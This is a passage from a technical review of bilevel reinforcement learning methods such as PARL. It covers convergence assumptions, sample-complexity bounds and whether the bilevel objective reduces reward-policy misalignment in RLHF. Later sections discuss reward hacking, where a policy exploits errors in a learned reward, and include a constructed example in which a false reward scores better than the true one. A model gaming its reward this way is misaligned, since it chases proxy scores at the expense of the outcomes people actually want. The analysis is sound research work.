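Assumption 4 is that the return satisfies the PL condition in $\theta$, has a unique optimum, and has a Hessian whose eigenvalues stay at least a fixed distance from zero. Chakraborty and colleagues say that softmax policies meet the PL and eigenvalue conditions.

Without the entropy bonus, the two-action softmax policy fails all three conditions. It has no finite optimum, and its curvature is zero at $\theta=0$. It also violates PL, because for $\nu=1$ the squared slope divided by the gap to the best value is $p^2(1-p)$. This ratio is 0.0098 at $p=0.99$ and 0.0010 at $p=0.999$, and it approaches zero as $p \to 1$, so no fixed $\mu>0$ satisfies the inequality.

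For the PL condition, the authors cite Lemma 8 of Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. That lemma proves something weaker:

$$\left\|\nabla_\theta V\right\| \ge C(\theta)\left[V^* - V(\theta)\right].$$

Lemma 8 uses the slope itself, whereas PL uses its square. When the gap is 0.01, PL requires a slope on the order of 0.1, but Lemma 8 guarantees only one on the order of 0.01. The factor $C(\theta)$ also varies with $\theta$. It is proportional to the lowest probability, across all states, that the policy gives to the optimal action, and it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

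The difference affects the convergence rate. Mei and colleagues use Lemma 8 to show that the gap shrinks like $1/t$ after $t$ policy steps, and they prove that plain softmax policy gradient cannot do better, apart from constant factors. The geometric convergence in PARL's Lemma 2 is therefore impossible for these policies. The constants can also make convergence very slow. In one of Mei and colleagues' examples, three actions have rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% is close to optimal after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it needs more than 7,000 steps just to move away from the second-best action. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems on which softmax policy gradient takes exponential time or longer to make substantial progress.

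Mei and colleagues prove that adding an entropy bonus gives an inequality with the same powers as PL. Its constant still depends on the action probabilities, but they show that training keeps these above a positive lower bound, so the return converges geometrically. But their softmax policies have a separate parameter for every action in every state, and adding the same number to all of a state's parameters leaves the policy unchanged. The return doesn't change in that direction either, so the optimum is not unique and the Hessian always has a zero eigenvalue, with or without the bonus.

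The eigenvalue condition also implies that the return is strongly concave, by a short argument that is not in the paper. Assumption 4 allows positive and negative eigenvalues but none near zero. Eigenvalues change continuously with $\theta$, so none can cross zero and change sign. They are all negative at the best policy, so they are negative everywhere, which makes the return strongly concave. Chakraborty and colleagues present their theorem as avoiding this requirement (as strong convexity, its equivalent for minimization), while Gaur and colleagues list it among PARL's assumptions. A strongly concave function falls without limit far from its peak, but Assumption 2 bounds the reward and therefore the return. No problem can satisfy both assumptions if $\theta$ can be any vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$, as in PARL.

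*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, November 2026) proves that PL alone causes this conflict, because a bounded function that satisfies PL with a fixed constant on the whole parameter space must be constant. It also shows by counterexample that well-behaved policies do not ensure PL. In the counterexample, the action probabilities are smooth and positive and the values can be represented exactly, but there is a stationary point that is not optimal. At that point the gradient is zero and the optimality gap is positive, which violates PL for every $\mu > 0$.

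The theorem can still hold in a restricted form, since its proof uses these properties only at the points training visits. In the two-action example with the bonus, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\nu=1$, the curvature is zero near $\theta=-0.76$, but it stays between about $-0.16$ and $-0.05$ as the policy climbs from $\theta=0$ to the optimum at $\theta=2$. PARL does not prove that training stays in such a region for every reward it encounters.

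### Penalty methods

Later work mostly tries to avoid the inverse Hessian. One way is to train a second policy that may give up a little return in exchange for a better upper-level score. For a small number $\sigma$, this policy $\theta_\sigma$ maximizes

$$G(\nu,\theta) - \frac{V(\nu,\theta^*(\nu)) - V(\nu,\theta)}{\sigma},$$

where $G(\nu,\theta)$ is the upper-level score on trajectories from the policy $\theta$. The hypergradient is then approximately

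$$\nabla_\nu G(\nu,\theta_\sigma) - \frac{\nabla_\nu V(\nu,\theta^*(\nu)) - \nabla_\nu V(\nu,\theta_\sigma)}{\sigma},$$

in which $\nabla_\nu$ holds the policy fixed. The difference between the two policies takes the place of the second derivatives.

In the two-action example with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\nu=1$, the exact hypergradient is $-0.0355$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the ordinary policy chooses A with probability 0.8808 and the second policy with probability 0.8772. Subtracting the first probability from the second and dividing by $\sigma$ gives $-0.0356$, close to the exact value. But if the probabilities are estimated from 17,000 sampled actions per policy, the typical error in their difference is as large as the difference itself. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.01 would require about a hundred times as many samples for the same relative error.

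In *Principled Penalty-Based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, Shen, Yang and Chen analyzed a penalty method for finite state and action spaces but did not count the samples it needs. Gaur and colleagues, whose 2025 paper shares an author with PARL, extended the approach to continuous spaces and counted samples. In their bound, the penalty approximation contributes a squared error of order $\sigma^2$, and sampling contributes $1/(\sigma^2 B)$ for a batch of size $B$. Reducing both to $\varepsilon$ requires $\sigma^2\approx\varepsilon$ and $B\approx\varepsilon^{-2}$. Over $\varepsilon^{-1}$ reward updates, the total is $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A further error remains if the network that estimates values cannot represent them accurately.

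This proof also assumes PL, and two later papers differ on which level the condition applies to. Saxena and colleagues (July 2026) place it on the outer-level objective, while the November paper places it on the lower level. The proof imposes it on $V+\sigma G$ as a function of the policy parameters, for every sufficiently small $\sigma$. This is the lower-level objective plus a small multiple of the upper-level one, so the November description is closer. The distinction matters because PL on the outer objective would make every stationary point globally optimal, which the 2025 paper does not prove.

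### The Boltzmann policy

The other way around the Hessian starts from a formula for the optimal policy. With an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$, and no restriction on the form of the policy, the best policy is the Boltzmann policy

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future return, including later entropy bonuses, after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Differentiating the logarithm gives

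$$\nabla_\nu\log\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\nabla_\nu Q(s,a) - \nabla_\nu V(s)}{\lambda}.$$

PARL needs an inverse Hessian to compute this derivative. The term $\nabla_\nu Q$ is the expected discounted sum of the reward's gradients along a trajectory, so ordinary value-learning methods can estimate it by treating $\nabla_\nu r_\nu$ as the reward. It has one component for every reward parameter, so there is a lot to learn when the reward model is a big network. In the two-action example, the formula gives $(1-0.881)/0.5 = 0.238$ for action A, the same value as implicit differentiation.

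Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) use this property for finite spaces in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-Gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*. Saxena and colleagues extend it to continuous spaces, where a neural network may be unable to represent the Boltzmann policy exactly. They assume that the best available policy is close to the Boltzmann policy, both in its log-probabilities and in how these change with the reward. Any mismatch leaves an error in the hypergradient that more samples do not remove. This approach avoids dividing a noisy difference by a shrinking $\sigma$, and reduces the count to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples over $\varepsilon^{-1}$ reward updates.

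### Shared trajectories

The November paper reaches a sample complexity of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ by reducing the noise in the penalty approach. It still compares two nearby policies, but it evaluates both on the same trajectories, reweighted. Most of the noise is then shared and cancels, so the noise in the difference shrinks along with the difference. The method makes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ reward updates, more than PARL's $\varepsilon^{-1}$, but each needs only a small batch whose size hardly depends on $\varepsilon$.

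Gaur and colleagues derive the curvature they need rather than assuming PL. They start the policy at a fixed reference policy, strongly penalize moving away from it, and prove that, with high probability, training stays in a region with this curvature. The proof requires a condition on the network at initialization and features that can represent the relevant values exactly. They tested the predicted rate on a small problem with one reward parameter and two policy parameters. Eight times as many interactions reduced the average squared hypergradient by a factor of about 2.86, compared with the predicted $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.83$.

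### Comparing the guarantees

The table gives the number of samples needed to reduce the squared hypergradient to order $\varepsilon$, omitting logarithmic factors. It includes a method for finite spaces by Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), which also avoids the Hessian. The entries for Shen, Yang and Zeng follow the comparison in the November paper.

| Work | How it handles the policy's response | Spaces | Main conditions on policy training | Samples |
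|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues (PARL) | Inverse Hessian | Continuous | PL, unique optimum, no eigenvalues near zero, exact derivatives | No count |
| Shen and colleagues | Penalty | Finite | Structure of finite policy spaces | No count |
| Yang and colleagues | Boltzmann policy | Finite | Entropy bonus | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | Penalty | Continuous | PL for $V+\sigma G$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
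| Zeng and colleagues | First derivatives only | Finite | PL that depends on the regularization, Hessian conditions | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Saxena and colleagues, July 2026 | Boltzmann policy | Continuous | Entropy bonus, policy class close to the Boltzmann policy | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Gaur and colleagues, November 2026 | Paired policies on shared trajectories | Continuous states, finite actions | Strong penalty for leaving a reference policy, conditions on initialization and features | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |

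Halving the hypergradient means dividing $\varepsilon$ by 4, which multiplies the number of samples by 128 at a rate of $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$, by 64 at $\varepsilon^{-3}$ and by 16 at $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The exponents alone do not determine which method needs fewer samples at a given accuracy, because the constants differ and can be large.

The methods also solve different problems. PARL considers how the best policy changes with the reward when there is no regularization. Yang and Saxena differentiate a policy's response to the reward when the policy also receives an entropy bonus. The November paper considers the best policy within a neighborhood of the reference policy, under a penalty whose strength must stay fixed, so its result cannot be extended to PARL's problem by letting the penalty shrink to zero. All the sample counts are for these other algorithms, and A-PARL still has none.

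## Does PARL remove the misalignment between reward and policy?

PARL only partly removes the misalignment between reward and policy. Chakraborty and colleagues use "misalignment" for three different problems, and their bilevel objective directly addresses one of them. In their experiments, A-PARL learns faster than two earlier methods, but they don't isolate the effect of the objective. The objective can also give a false reward a better score than the true one.

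### Three problems under one name

In the paper's introduction, misalignment means the reward is wrong, as in its example of a self-driving car that learns to ignore safety. In the section on RLHF, misalignment comes from fitting the reward model to the wrong trajectories, which leaves it inaccurate for the current policy's behavior. In the experiments, it means the policy exploits errors in the learned reward. The learned reward keeps rising while the true return stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

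PARL's upper level evaluates $\nu$ on trajectories from the policy that $\nu$ produces, so it addresses the problem of fitting the reward on the wrong trajectories. Whether it corrects a wrong reward depends on the human labels, which carry information about what people want, but only about the behavior they see.

Exploitation is harder to detect. Suppose the reward model for a walking robot overvalues hopping, and the policy learns to hop all the time. People then compare hops only with other hops. The reward model may predict their preferences very well and still be wrong about how hopping compares with walking, because the comparisons contain no walking.

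Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much fresh comparisons alone reduce exploitation. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and fitting much smaller reward models to its answers. Policies that had moved far from the starting model fell to negative scores from the simulated rater after one round, but policies at the same distance still had positive scores after four. The gains shrank after the third round, and some exploitation remained in every variant.

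The best variant trained the reward model on comparisons from all rounds instead of only the latest. Part of its advantage may come from having more data. Still, the result fits poorly with PARL, whose upper level uses only the current policy's trajectories.

### The robot-control experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues report results on three simulated tasks. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to move forward without falling. In Door Open and Button Press, a robot arm has to open a randomly placed door or press a randomly placed button. The plotted curves are averages over five random seeds. The appendix describes a fourth task, Cheetah, but the paper includes no plotted results for it.

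A program took the place of human raters and compared trajectories using the true reward. To make it more like a person, the authors added randomness, mistakes and a tendency to give more weight to the end of a clip. Because the true reward is known, they could measure each policy's true return and compare it with that of an "oracle" agent trained directly on that reward.

One baseline was PEBBLE, a 2021 method that pretrains the policy without any reward and rescores old experience whenever the reward model changes. The other was PEBBLE with SURF, which adds altered copies of the data and uses the reward model to label more clips. Chakraborty and colleagues limited these additions to keep the comparison fair, and they acknowledge that more or better augmentation could improve SURF significantly. The comparison therefore doesn't show how A-PARL would do against the best version of SURF.

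A-PARL reaches higher returns than both baselines and approaches the oracle sooner. The paper reports that it solves a task with up to 63% fewer samples than a baseline, without specifying which task.

Chakraborty and colleagues also compare behavior on Door Open after 500,000 environment steps. The A-PARL policy opens the door, while the PEBBLE policy gets stuck. They present this as a check for reward hacking, but a policy can also get stuck because it has not yet learned the task. To show reward hacking, they would have to show that PEBBLE's learned reward was high while the arm was failing.

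The main gap is that the paper reports no run of A-PARL with the trajectory term switched off and everything else unchanged. Such an ablation would separate the effect of the bilevel objective from that of any other difference in the code. PEBBLE already collects new comparisons during training, so the experiment needed to isolate the trajectory term.

The code uses first-order approximations, but the paper does not specify which second derivatives they omit. This raises a further doubt because $\nu$ affects the trained policy only through the mixed second derivative $\nabla^2_{\nu\theta}V$. An approximation that omits only the curvature still has a trajectory term, but if it also omits the mixed derivative, that term is zero and the method reduces to ordinary refitting.

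### A false reward with a better score

The RLHF objective scores how well the reward predicts people's answers. Even in an exact implementation, a reward can therefore score well by leading the policy to trajectories where those answers are easy to predict, whether or not the outcomes are good.

The following example is not from the paper. An agent chooses between two regions. Region A always returns 10, and region B returns 0 or 5 with equal chance. People compare outcomes by their true returns, following the Bradley-Terry model. Compare the true reward with a false one that values A at 0 and adds 5 to everything in B:

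| Reward model | Value of A | Value of B | Policy goes to | Average true return | Upper-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 0 or 5 | A | 10 | −0.693 |
| False | 0 | 5 or 10 | B | 2.5 | −0.367 |

Under the true reward, both trajectories in every comparison return 10. People's answers are coin tosses, and the best possible score is $\log 0.5 = -0.693$. Under the false reward, two visits to B have the same outcome half the time, which again scores $-0.693$. In the other half they differ by 5. The model gives the better outcome a 99.3% chance of winning, which is exactly how often people choose it, and the average score is $-0.040$. The overall score is

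$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.693) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.040) \approx -0.367.$$

With the false reward, the agent loses three quarters of its return, yet that reward still gets the better score. It is correct for everything inside B, and its one error is the ranking of A against B, which none of the comparisons test.

Refitting on fresh comparisons would not correct this error either, because the fitting term is zero. But ordinary refitting scores the two rewards equally, whereas PARL's objective scores the false one better. The nonzero hypergradient at the true reward in the two-action example has the same cause.

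A run of A-PARL may not end up at the false reward, because gradient ascent moves in small steps and a policy that never leaves A produces no signal that B would be easier to predict. But the example is about which reward scores higher under the objective, so a more powerful optimizer would not help.

### Accurate forecasts and predictable outcomes

The distinction between stable and optimal models in *Performative Prediction* explains why this happens. Its main illustration is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For one value of an observed feature, the forecaster announces a probability of heads of $\tfrac12 + \theta$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu + \varepsilon\theta$. For the other value, both lean equally far toward tails. With squared error as the loss, the stable and optimal forecasts are

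$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose that $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2. The stable forecast is 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83.3%, but the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. The optimal forecast is less accurate about the probability, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because exaggerating makes the coin land heads more often, and so makes the outcome easier to predict.

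In the two-region example, both rewards are stable, because each predicts the comparisons it generates at least as well as any other model would. The true reward is not optimal, because the false one scores higher. *Performative Prediction* proves that stable and optimal points lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and the data change only gradually with the model. This result does not apply here, because a tiny change in the reward can switch the policy from A to B.

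Preferring an optimal point makes sense when the objective measures something people want. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies environments that change in response to the agent's policy, and criticizes earlier methods for converging to stable policies that can be suboptimal. The objective there is the return itself, so an optimal policy is better than one that is only stable. The same is true for the planner in the tax example, but not for RLHF.

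### Possible repairs

Restoring the regularizer $Z(\nu)$, which the RLHF objective leaves out, would help only if $Z$ contained outside information about which reward is right, such as a trusted earlier reward model. A generic penalty on the squared size of the rewards would treat the two models in the example alike, because each assigns the values 0, 5 and 10.

Another repair is to include comparisons from outside the current policy. In the example, the false reward does very badly on comparisons between A and B, so the true reward scores better if these make up more than about 4% of all comparisons. A subtler false reward, which values A at just under 7.5 and B still at 5 or 10, also sends the policy to B, and it scores better than the true reward until the share reaches about 20%. The designer would have to fix this share in advance, so that the reward model cannot influence it.

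The most direct solution is to specify the upper-level utility in advance. In another of the paper's examples, a designer chooses where to put a workbench so that a robot arm uses little energy. The workbench's position determines the arm's reward, but it cannot change the definition of the designer's score, which is the energy used. If the upper-level utility is the true return, the two-region example also gives the right answer, since the true reward scores 10 and the false one scores 2.5. However, people turn to RLHF when they cannot write such a utility down.

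### Tests on language models

Chakraborty was also an author of a follow-up for language models. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, write that the approximations used for PARL's robots "can be arbitrarily bad", and they avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. At their lower level, a language model maximizes reward minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from a starting model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. The best policy for a reward $r$ then satisfies

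$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt } x.$$

The last term cancels when people compare two responses $y$ to the same prompt, so Ding and colleagues substitute this expression into the upper level and get an objective that depends only on the policy's parameters. Its gradient again has two parts. The first is the update of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The second corresponds to PARL's trajectory term and, according to the paper, pushes the model to generate pairs of responses that are "as diverse as possible".

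Diverse pairs are useful for collecting data because people's choices between very different responses are more informative than choices between similar ones. But in SAIL the model that generates the pairs is also the finished product. Users want the best response to their question, so they have no use for a model that sometimes gives a worse one for contrast.

Ding and colleagues tested three variants. DDP keeps the responses in an existing dataset but takes some preference labels from the model's own implicit reward. DPP also generates some of the responses with the current model. DPR generates responses too, but a separate reward model labels them. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's response beat the preferred response in the dataset:

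| Model | DPO | DDP | DPP | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 34.2% | 40.9% | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 36.4% | 50.4% | 47.2% |

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, the gains were smaller. Llama-3 scored 8.05 with DPO, 8.33 with DPP and 8.61 with DPR, while Phi-3 scored 8.44, 8.55 and 8.37 with the same three methods. On a model with half a billion parameters, DPP took 86% more training time than DPO, and DPR took 189% more.

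The two variants that include the trajectory term, DPP and DPR, have the highest win rates. They are also the two that train on fresh responses, while the main baseline, DPO, uses a fixed dataset. Ding and colleagues left iterative DPO, which also uses fresh responses, out of the main baselines because of the resources it requires. The table therefore cannot show how much of the gain comes from the trajectory term.

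The problem with predictable comparisons gets worse when the model provides its own labels. If it draws them from its own predicted probabilities, its expected score on them is highest when it is certain of every answer, right or wrong. Only the original human labels counteract this effect.

Later work on SAIL has focused on other questions. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions and with an additional penalty for moving away from a reference model, training converges geometrically to the global optimum of the regularized objective. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) optimizes for the worst case among label distributions close to the assumed one, which protects against wrong labels, but the labels in the two-region example are correct.

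Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to testing the trajectory term. They trained a small language model to write happy tweets, using four-layer transformers for both the policy and the reward model. They replaced the human rater with a rule-based sentiment analyzer that scored each text from −1 to 1, and labeled the higher-scoring text in each pair as preferred. The upper level was PARL's RLHF objective. One baseline, "Partial SGD", alternated between updating the reward model and the policy after every pair, but used only the fitting term to update the reward model.

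The full method produced happier tweets than Partial SGD. This was measured by the sentiment score itself, not the reward model's accuracy, so it is some evidence that the trajectory term can improve outcomes. However, Zeng and colleagues show the result as a curve without stating the scores, and their method also differs from Partial SGD in training a second policy to estimate the hypergradient. The task is also easy for the objective, since sentiment varies widely between tweets and a rule decides every comparison.

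In the other experiment, the upper level chose where to place a goal in a 10-by-10 grid, and a formula fixed in advance scored both the goal's position and the resulting policy. Partial SGD again failed to reach the best value. The derivative it omits matters for the same reason as in the tax example, and predictability is not involved.

### Reweighting old comparisons

If the trouble is only that the reward model was fitted on the wrong trajectories, there is a simpler remedy than a bilevel objective. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* keeps the original comparisons but changes how much each one counts. If the old policy generated the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, the pair gets the weight

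$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

A pair counts four times as much if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to generate each response. The probability that people prefer one response to the other cancels out of this weight, because it does not depend on which policy generated them. The method needs no new labels and no derivative of the policy with respect to the reward. It corrects the fitting term but leaves out the trajectory term, so at best it leads to a stable point.

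The experiments used a large reward model as the simulated rater. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary RLHF beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and three rounds with reweighting raised this to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figure rose from 64.9% to 79.8%, based on a single run. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three points.

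The 10.7-point gain on summarization is close to SAIL's 11.3-point gain over DPO with DPP on Llama-3, but the tasks, judges and baselines differ. Much of the gain on summarization may come from moving the penalty's reference point rather than from reweighting. Each round keeps the policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed ablation, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without any correction to the reward model.

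The weights in the language experiments were also very mild. Large weights make the fit noisy, so the authors raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead continually adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during training, without new labels, and reports faster learning and better results on a separate test set.

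The two-region example shows an advantage of mild weights. Suppose the original comparisons include some between A and B. Once the policy goes only to B, exact reweighting gives those pairs a weight of zero, although only they reveal that the reward is false. Mild weights keep them in the fit.
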